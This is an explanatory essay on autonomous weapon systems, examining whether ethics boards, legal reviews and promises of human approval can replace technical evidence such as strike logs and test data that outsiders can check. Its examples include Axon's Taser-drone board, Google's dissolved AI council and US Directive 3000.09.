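# Autonomous weapons: can ethics boards and human-in-the-loop promises replace technical evidence that outsiders can check?

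## Autonomous weapons and two ways of vouching for them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (use force against) targets without a person carrying out those steps. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and some contain no AI at all. Since about 1980, navies have had automatic guns to defend against incoming missiles. More recently, machine learning and better sensors have let software recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings, and armed forces have begun to field weapons that fly out and search for something to attack.

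Governments and companies that make or buy autonomous weapons have to explain how anyone can know the weapons are under control. Some of their answers concern people and procedures, such as an ethics board that examined the project, military lawyers who cleared the weapon, or an operator who approves every strike. Other answers consist of evidence an outsider can examine, such as a log of the strike, trial results, or a limit built into the machine. Much of the public argument is about whether assurances about people and procedures make this evidence unnecessary.

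### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. The US Navy developed it, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the gun searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and assesses the result with no operator input during an engagement. A crew could hardly do all this by hand in the seconds before a low-flying missile hits.

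The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles over an area until its sensor finds a target and then dives into the target. Its sensor searches for emissions from air-defence radars. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal but not the particular radar, and they may not know that the radar is there.

Both weapons use the mechanism that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, treats as the defining feature of autonomy. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon applies force when the measurement fits a generalised "target profile". The user knows the profile but does not know beforehand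 which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. A landmine fits this description and so counts as a crude autonomous weapon.

Current use is narrower than the definition. Armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. An operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC expects these practices to become less restrictive, citing swarms, offensive loitering munitions and the spread of AI in targeting.

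A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, though news reports often confuse the two. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes drones that a person flies from a distance, controlling any use of their weapons at all times. Adding an autopilot does not make such a drone an autonomous weapon. Under the ICRC's definition, a feature that keeps the weapon locked on to a target that a person has already picked doesn't either. The distinction depends on who or what picks the target, so a software change could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without changing the airframe.

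A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but applies no force itself; people decide whether to strike. The US Defense Department's Project Maven applies computer vision to video and satellite images to detect and classify objects. Israel's Habsora, also known as the Gospel, reportedly compares telephone, image and location data and flags possible targets for analysts. At least one human decision always comes between such a system's output and a strike, but Sari notes that in some cases automation may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software has proposed.

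People who accept this outline still disagree about what it should cover. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition is too broad to be very useful, since it covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a loose reading of "engage", a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. They would keep it as a base and add terms for each purpose, such as whether the weapon attacks people or objects.

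Very narrow definitions cause a different problem. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The public could learn nothing from that statement about the Phalanx guns on the Royal Navy's ships. The ministry has since softened the definition, but the value of any promise not to have autonomous weapons still depends on how "autonomous" is defined.

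States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a broad working characterisation of them by consensus. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function determines whether it qualifies: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The chair also distinguished between officers choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, and officers setting only a category within which the system determines which objects to attack. In the second case, the system remains an autonomous weapon. The US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is also broad and includes weapons that an operator can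 override.

Under a definition based on capability, a loitering munition that can operate either with or without human approval counts as an autonomous weapon, even if its owner has promised never to use the automatic mode. The promise concerns a setting, and the two settings look the same from the outside.

### One engagement, step by step

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role while a weapon is operating. For example, a loitering munition might search for enemy air-defence radars along a stretch of coast, after a commander has set the area, the hours and the type of radar before launch.

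1. Detect. The munition's sensor picks up a radar signal.
2. Identify. Software compares the signal with the stored profile and finds a match.
3. Select. Two matching radars are transmitting, and the software ranks one above the other.
4. Approve. An operator at a ground station looks at the proposed target, its position and any camera picture, and authorises the attack or refuses it.
5. Fire. The munition dives.
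6. Assess. An analyst, or more software, checks whether the radar has gone silent and what else the explosion hit.

With a human in the loop, the munition selects a target and then waits for the operator's approval before attacking. With a human on the loop, it dives as soon as it has selected a target, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator, who is watching, breaks it off. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack after activation, perhaps because the munition has no radio link. The arrangement can change in mid-flight. For example, if the enemy jams the link, an operator who was on the loop is now out of it.

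People can also be involved at other stages. An analyst might check the match at the identification step, and the commander has already made the largest choices before launch. Sari describes target selection under NATO doctrine as a long process of narrowing down. Political authorities decide which sets of targets staff may consider, intelligence officers test what they know about each candidate, reviewers check whether it is a lawful objective, and a unit must positively identify it before firing. A machine could in principle do any of these tasks, but an autonomous weapon normally takes over only the last part, matching an object against a profile that people have written.

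For that reason, some writers think the operator gets too much attention. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators in some ways have the least control of the three. They may have to keep up with a machine's speed or watch a quiet screen for hours, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The phrase "a human in the loop" covers only the approval step in this chain, and doesn't specify what the person there knew or could have done.

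### The rules an attack must satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon is used. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precautions, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

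Autonomy makes these rules harder to apply because the person responsible does not know which object the weapon will strike. The ICRC concludes that when commanders activate the weapon, they must judge every strike it could carry out over the whole area and period. Nobody can do that for an open-ended mission in a city, so the ICRC wants tight limits on the type of target, the area and the time. The type matters because the legal status of some objects can change. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian vehicle that soldiers have borrowed for a trip to the front is one only while they use it. A commander who activated the weapon in the morning cannot know what the vehicle will be carrying in the afternoon.

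Sari reads the law differently on one point. In this reading, the duty to verify a target under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to the actual person or object under attack. The duty therefore lasts until someone or something has identified that person or object, and a commander cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon. The disagreement affects what a later investigator would need. If the ICRC is right, the investigator mainly needs to establish what the commander knew and assumed at launch. If Sari is right, part of the verification happens while the software is running, so the investigator must find out what the sensors registered and how the software classified it.

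### Accountability, process assurance and technical evidence

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose the munition on the coast destroys a fishing boat because the software has wrongly matched the boat's navigation radar to the profile. The actor might be the commander who set the area, and the forum a court martial, a civilian court or a public inquiry. If the commander gives an account at a press conference and goes back to work, that is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because there has been no judgement or consequence. If the air force quietly dismisses the commander, that also falls short, because nobody has explained anything.

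The munition cannot be the actor, since it can neither justify itself nor suffer a penalty. States seem to agree. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The worry is that they might disappear, which Horowitz and Scharre describe as an "accountability gap". People designed, tested, built and launched the weapon, but none of them chose the target it wrongly struck, so it is possible that nobody answers for the deaths.

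Process assurance is a claim of safety or lawfulness that rests on who reviewed or approved something. A company offers it when it announces that its ethics board has approved a targeting product. A defence ministry offers it when it states that its lawyers have carried out a legal weapons review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of the protocol's parties before they adopt a new weapon. An air force offers it when it promises that an operator approves every strike.

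Technical evidence consists of logs, test results, software measurements or built-in limits that someone can check without trusting the organisation that made them. One example is a tamper-evident log (one in which any later change can be detected) of what was on the operator's screen and how many seconds passed before approval. Another is data from realistic trials, detailed enough for outside engineers to redo the calculations. A third is a limit built into the munition, such as a timer that disarms it after an hour, if an inspector can examine the timer on the actual weapon.

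The condition about checking is the most important part of this definition. A test report in a ministry's safe may be excellent engineering, but members of the public have only the ministry's word that the tests went well. A judge with a security clearance might be able to read the same report and call the engineers as witnesses. Whether something is technical evidence therefore depends partly on who is trying to check it.

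The two kinds of assurance are connected, because a legal reviewer cannot assess a weapon without facts about how it behaves. The ICRC argues that the reviewer must be able to anticipate how the weapon will operate, and that states must repeat the review if machine learning later changes how it selects or engages targets. A competent review will therefore rely on test results, and the dispute is over whether outsiders can see any of them.

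The Geneva drafts include both kinds of measure. The December 2025 text lists legal reviews, training and a responsible chain of command alongside testing in realistic simulations, self-destruct mechanisms and a defined perimeter. A later draft added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep. Traceability means being able to follow a system's output back to its data, software version, settings and human decisions. But the December text gives outsiders no right to inspect anything. It assigns the duty to investigate incidents to "effective internal mechanisms" and lets states choose whether to exchange their practices on legal review.

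### Can process replace evidence?

The substitution claim is that process assurance is enough without technical evidence. The argument against it follows.

1. Accountability needs a forum that can find out what happened and who decided.
2. Ethics boards and promises of human approval do not produce that information by themselves.
3. Technical evidence can produce it.

Therefore process assurance cannot replace technical evidence.

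The opening premise comes almost directly from Bovens, since a forum that cannot establish the facts has nothing to judge. In the case of the fishing boat, a court would want to know whether the software misread the signal, whether the commander had drawn the area too wide, and whether an operator approved the strike and on what information. A board that approved the product two years earlier knows none of this, and a general promise that someone approves every strike does not identify who approved this one. Just Security partly supports the point, saying that states "cannot rely on vague assurances of human control" and must specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised. But a state could specify all of that in a manual without producing any logs.

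The argument is only that boards and promises do not produce the information "by themselves". Boards may keep minutes and operators can testify, so the critic has to hold that minutes and memories leave gaps that only records from the machine can fill. Nor does the argument show that technical evidence does produce the information, only that it "can". The log may have no copy of the operator's screen, or the unit under investigation may hold the only copy of the log. The conclusion is also limited to accountability, so someone could accept it and still believe that good procedure makes a weapon safe and its use lawful, even if no outsider can confirm it.

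Defenders of process can set out their case in the same form.

1. Whether an attack was lawful is a human judgement, and no log contains it.
2. Records matter only if an institution reads them and acts on them.
3. Armed forces already run dangerous systems through procedure.

Therefore sound process can be enough, and technical evidence for outsiders is not needed.

The point about judgement has good support. The ICRC holds that deciding who is a combatant or what is a military objective requires judgements about context and value that are hard to reduce to a formula. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base in wartime for private gain keeps a civilian's protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is taking part in hostilities and loses that protection while doing so. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. Proportionality is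 no easier to assess, because no measurement can establish that civilian harm was "excessive".

The premise about institutions is close to common sense. Even a perfect log changes nothing if no prosecutor can demand it. But an inquiry that can question officers under oath may learn a great deal from testimony and documents.

As for procedure, Horowitz and Scharre mention the stringent safeguards that nuclear weapons require against unauthorised use. They also count it as meaningful human control when a fighter pilot has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers. Training, rules of engagement and a chain of command support the pilot's decision. Just Security similarly argues that the limits commanders set on area, time and type of target can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

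Neither of these sources defends the substitution claim, nor does the ICRC, which writes that legal reviews are not sufficient on their own and also wants binding limits on the weapons. The argument that lawfulness takes judgement and records need people to read them shows that technical evidence is not sufficient, but the substitution claim is that such evidence is not necessary. To support that, a defender has to rely on armed forces' track record with procedures. Even the nuclear case is mixed, because the safeguards include coded locks on the weapons as well as rules for the people who handle them.

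Critics and defenders can agree that a court needs facts and that a log is useless without a court. They disagree about whether the court in the fishing-boat case could reconstruct the strike from orders, minutes and testimony, or would need the munition's log to learn which signal the weapon had followed.

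## Ethics boards and weapons review panels

When a company or ministry cites its ethics board, it can mean any of several bodies with quite different powers. Many boards only give advice, and the organisation can ignore it without telling anyone. Some boards publish their advice, so an organisation that ignores it may have to explain itself. A review panel has more power, because a law or an internal order requires its approval before a project can go ahead.

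The value of a review body's verdict depends on who appoints its members, what they are allowed to see, whether they can stop a project, and whether outsiders can read their findings. Even honest experts can reach a worthless verdict if the company shows them only a sales presentation.

### Axon and Google

Axon, an American company formerly called Taser International, sells stun guns, body cameras and software to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in law, computing, policing and civil rights. Axon chose the members and decided which plans to show them, and the board could not block a product. But when the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras in 2019, Axon agreed to leave it out.

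Axon later brought the board a plan for a drone that carries a Taser. An operator would fly the drone and decide when to fire, so it would not have been an autonomous weapon. For more than a year the board and the company discussed a narrow trial, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and they started work on a public report.

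On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and proposed stationing them in schools. The plan went far beyond the trial that the board had rejected, which was limited to the police. In a statement the same day, the board said its members had disagreed about police drones but were all concerned about how Axon had handled the school plan.

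On 5 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project. Nine members of the board resigned and published their reasons the next day. They wrote that they had pleaded with the company to hold back, that the plan would bring constant surveillance into schools, and that a Taser drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. Smith replied that the drone was an idea, not a product, and regretted that members had left before the company could address their questions. Axon later set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which, like the board, can only advise.

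Axon had promised that a person would make every decision to use force, but that promise did not address the board's objections. The members were worried about where the drones would be, who would watch the cameras and whether the whole idea could work.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. Google had appointed eight members, planned four meetings for that year and promised to publish a summary of the discussions. The members included the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By then, more than 2,000 Google employees had signed a petition to remove James, mainly over her statements about transgender people, and another member had withdrawn. Google had picked the members itself, so employees who objected to one of them had no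 appointment process to appeal to and could only oppose the council as a whole.

### Boards that advise defence ministries

Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, launched a defence ethics committee in January 2020 with 18 civilian and military members. It has no veto and considers general questions, such as drugs or implants that might enhance soldiers, rather than particular weapons. The ministry has published the committee's main opinions.

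In an April 2021 opinion, the committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons on ethical, legal and military grounds. It would accept weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders first assess the situation and set limits of time and space.

The committee counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it could both change its own operating rules beyond the framework its users had set and act without any assessment by military command. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, follows fixed rules in an area its users have chosen. It would presumably be allowed, although most definitions make it an autonomous weapon. The renunciation therefore covers few existing weapons, if any. Readers can work this out because the opinion is public.

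The British Ministry of Defence has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel that includes academics, people from industry and other outside specialists. The panel advised on the ethical principles for AI that the ministry published in June 2022. A senior ministry official chairs the panel, which the ministry describes as advisory, with no formal decision-making power. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, agendas and minutes. The committee also wanted the panel to examine how the armed forces apply the principles in practice.

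Neither body can stop a weapon, but critics can challenge the French opinion line by line because it is public, unlike advice that stays in a ministry's minutes.

### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

Advice from a board can also end up in binding rules. The Defense Innovation Board is a panel of technology experts that the Pentagon appoints. In October 2019, when Google's former chairman Eric Schmidt chaired it, the board published five principles for military AI. The Pentagon had asked for them but did not have to follow them, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). The board spent 15 months on the work. It consulted more than 100 experts, from retired generals to human rights lawyers, reviewed almost 200 pages of public comments, and ran a wargame that drew on classified information.

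In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted an edited form of the principles, under the headings responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Directive 3000.09 now repeats them. "Traceable" means that "relevant personnel" appropriately understand the technology and how the department develops and operates it, with methods, data sources and design documents that they can audit. Much of the current American language about auditable military AI comes from this definition. The better-known phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is older and appears in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012).

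Traceability in this sense mainly concerns how engineers build and document a system. The principle does not expressly call for a record that would let an investigator reconstruct a single strike, and the people who are supposed to understand the system work for or with the department.

The department also changed some of the board's wording. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted text leaves out "outcomes". For systems that misbehave, the board's final report referred to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", while the adopted principle mentions only the ability to disengage or deactivate. Breaking Defense reported that board member Danny Hillis felt strongly that the word "human" belonged in that passage. These edits may have made little difference in practice. Still, the word "outcomes"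 was useful for accountability because a victim's complaint starts from an outcome. Outsiders can see that it was removed only because the board published its own version.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Because it is an internal order, not a statute, the department can rewrite it. It also applies only to the department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

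The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. This does not require a human in the loop, and the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that work without one. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person could assess the area and launch the weapon, which could then operate by itself.

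NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this. Someone who relied on the official's statement would expect a human to approve every strike, but the policy allows weapons that don't need that approval.

The department has never defined "appropriate levels" in the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that the right amount of human judgement varies between weapons, and a gun defending a ship does leave people a very different amount of time to decide than a munition searching for targets over land. But without a definition, an outsider can hardly show that a reviewer was wrong to approve a weapon.

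For a new munition that searches a coast for enemy radars, the process would run as follows.

1. Classify it. If the munition is meant to attack only particular radars, or a particular group of them, that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous. If it has even one mode in which it is meant to choose for itself from a type of radar, it is autonomous.
2. Look for an exemption. The munition is an offensive weapon and attacks by itself, so none applies.
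3. Review it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
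4. Test it. The responsible military service tests the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and looks for unexpected behaviour.
5. Review it again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The three officials now need test results, trained operators, controls that operators can readily understand, a monitoring arrangement and a completed legal review. They also verify that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly if it misbehaves.
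6. Keep watching it. If new software, targets or surroundings take the munition substantially outside what the officials approved, both reviews start again.

If the officials refuse, the department may not develop or field the weapon. No advisory board has that power.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The largest is probably semi-autonomous weapons. Another is supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and the last covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Ordinary acquisition rules, testing and legal review still apply to all four groups.

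At the Pentagon, a promise of human approval helps exempt semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. If a service intends an operator to select every target and leaves out any autonomous mode, it does not need the three senior signatures. The weapon would be exempt even if the operator had only five seconds and a blurred picture. The directive does require clear displays and controls for semi-autonomous weapons too, but no senior panel checks that the displays are good enough.

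The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to decision-support software. It therefore does not require senior review of a program that ranks a thousand possible targets for human analysts, even if the analysts reject almost none of them.

The directive's testing requirements are broad but set no numerical pass mark. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, and reviewers must see that the risk of unintended attacks is acceptable. The directive leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to develop minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester, sets standards for realistic trials and for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The Department of Defense requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but the directive gives the public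 no right to see the results.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them, along with the list of things that reviewers must verify. The separate section on testing has no waiver clause, so on paper the tests are still required, but after a waiver no senior official has to look at the results before the weapon is used in war.

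Outsiders can read these rules but learn little about how officials apply them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons and how it has used the directive. The working group that supports the reviewers includes only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces.

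Congress sees more than the public does. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a series of defence acts has required the department to brief committees within 30 days of changing the directive, to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify committees of any waiver within 30 days. A waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, although the department may add a classified annex. Committees can question officials and cut budgets, so they come close to a forum in Bovens's sense. However, the notice need not include test data.

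### The directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and called for a review every year after that, because AI capabilities are changing so fast (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what the department would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

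The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one outsiders can hold the department to.

Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn much of the directive into law. In June it finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, by the Arms Control Association (2026), reports that the draft would write the existing reviews into statute. A defence secretary could then no longer remove the requirement for them by rewriting the directive.

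The draft would also specify some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The department would have to set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Targeting records are the most important addition for accountability. The directive's reviews happen before anyone uses a weapon, so they can't show what it did on a particular day, as a targeting record would. In the case of the fishing boat with the wrong radar signal, an investigator could ask for the record of the match instead of relying on the reviewers' earlier opinion that mismatches were unlikely. The record would count as technical evidence only if someone outside the department could obtain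 it and had reason to believe that nobody had altered it.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only categorical ban the association describes covers decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also reports a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Lethal force would be illegal only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so much would still depend on how that phrase is interpreted.

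The draft makes the Pentagon's chief tester responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents. But the same year's budget request would have cut funding for the tester's office by two-thirds, so it was unclear who would do the testing.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Small Wars Journal reported that Senator Mark Kelly, whose proposals had gone into the AI provisions, voted against the bill. The House committee's draft took a different approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the draft would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including software that develops targets. Those guidelines would begin to cover the decision-support systems that the directive leaves out.

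These provisions are not law. A compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was printed on 8 December 2026. Where its titles on procurement and research address autonomy, they deal mostly with buying and developing it, with sections on the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels and on autonomous defences against small drones. Those titles do not include the Senate's rules on human judgement, and as of that date it was uncertain whether the rules would become law through another part of the bill.

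The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Senate committee had proposed something similar in June, and Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) is headed "Establishment of United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command".

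*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not provide it, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

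The announced plan for the new command does not remove the senior reviews, but the command could change how they work. Under the directive, the military services and a few other bodies that develop weapons submit them for approval, and combatant commanders must use them within the limits of that approval. US Special Operations Command is the only combatant command that the directive names among the bodies that submit weapons. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and officials are to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of December. If it gets those powers, it could be both developer and user, and the department would have to make clear that the command must submit its weapons for review as the services do. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, which gives it a motive to ask for waivers.

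### What boards are good for

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a project? | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board | The company | Plans the company shares | No | Reports and statements by members |
| Google's 2019 council | The company | Nothing, as it never met | No | Nothing |
| French defence ethics committee | The defence minister | General questions of policy | No | Its main opinions |
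| British AI ethics panel | The Ministry of Defence | Mainly general policy | No | The ministry's account of its work |
| Defense Innovation Board, on AI principles | The Pentagon | General policy, with some classified material | No | Its principles and recommendations |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | They sit by virtue of their office | Designs, test results and legal reviews | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver | The rules, but few decisions |

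The best argument for boards is that they can object before a weapon is built, whereas logs require a working machine and inquiries usually start after someone has died. Axon's board considered the Taser drone while it was still a proposal, when dropping it would have cost the company little. Early advice from the board had worked three years before, on face recognition. The board objected to the drone in time too, but it lacked the power to stop the company from overriding it.

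Boards also bring in expertise, with fairly good results. The Defense Innovation Board's principles are now part of a binding directive, which is more than most advisers achieve. The French committee produced definitions precise enough for others to criticise. But expertise matters less when the organisation controls what the experts may look at, and none of the advisory boards discussed here had a right to test a weapon or demand its data.

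A board can also leave a record of dissent. The public learned from the eight-to-four vote that informed people had considered the drone and that most of them had rejected even a limited trial. A court could use such a record to show that a company knew of a risk. But the public knows about the vote because members disclosed it. The three senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 may disagree just as sharply, and any one of them can block a weapon because all three must approve it. Outsiders would probably never hear about the disagreement or the blocked weapon.

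Resignation is the strongest signal an adviser can send, and the Axon case is about as favourable an example as one could find. The company paused the project within three days of announcing it, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the board, because the plan had also met wide public criticism. An adviser can also use this signal only once. After the nine left, Axon could appoint new advisers, and the people who knew the project best no longer had access to it. Secrecy law may also prevent an official who resigns over a classified weapon from explaining why.

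Suppose a court is investigating the strike on the fishing boat. An ethics board's opinion might show that somebody had warned about this kind of weapon. The file from a senior review would be more useful, because it should contain the test results the officials had and their reasons for accepting the risk to boats like this one. A judge could learn from it whether the department knew that the software confused civilian radars with military ones. The judge would still need records from the day of the strike to find out whether that confusion caused it.

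## What an operator's approval shows

A weapon may not need senior review at the Pentagon if an operator is meant to select every target, and governments promise the public similar human control. An approval by itself shows only that someone at the controls pressed a button. How much more it shows depends on what that person knew, how long they had, and what would have happened if they had said no.

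The phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that people can also define the loop however they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car in front. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners and scholars have proposed.

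### Four conditions

An approval is evidence about a target only if the operator had relevant information, had time to use it, and could refuse. An outsider also needs some sign that operators sometimes refused.

If the operator of the coastal munition sees a map symbol and the words "air-defence radar, 94% match", they have only the software's conclusion to go on. A camera image of a fishing boat would let them check that conclusion separately. The software may also keep some information off the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) describes ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. If the software has already filtered out the alternatives, the commander can't weigh them at all.

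Operators have less time to check each proposal as the number of proposals grows. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty staff instead of more than two thousand. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

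An operator's ability to refuse depends partly on workplace procedures and incentives. A "reject" button does little good if each rejection requires a written explanation while an approval takes one click, or if commanders judge staff by how many targets they approve. War on the Rocks attributes the problem mostly to doctrine, command climate and how institutions evaluate people, and less to the software.

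Refusals are easy to count, but it is hard to tell from the number whether an operator is checking the software's proposals. If an operator has approved a thousand in a row, the software may have been right every time, or the operator may have stopped checking them.

### A worked example

In this invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correctly identified and 100 are misidentified. Two reviewers each go through the full list. Reviewer A approves 98% of the correctly identified targets and 95% of the misidentified ones. Reviewer B approves 95% of the correctly identified targets and 20% of the misidentified ones.

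| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct targets approved, out of 900 | 882 | 855 |
| Wrong targets approved, out of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| All targets approved | 977 | 875 |
| Share of approved targets that are correct | 90.3% | 97.7% |

Before review, 90% of the targets on the list were correct. Reviewer A's approval raises the chance that a target is correct only to 90.3%, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it, even though a person approved every target.

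By Bayes's rule, the odds that an approved target is correct equal the odds before review times the ratio of the approval rate for correct targets to the approval rate for wrong ones. The odds start at 9 to 1. Reviewer A's approval multiplies them by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and Reviewer B's by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Approval is evidence of a correct target only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1.

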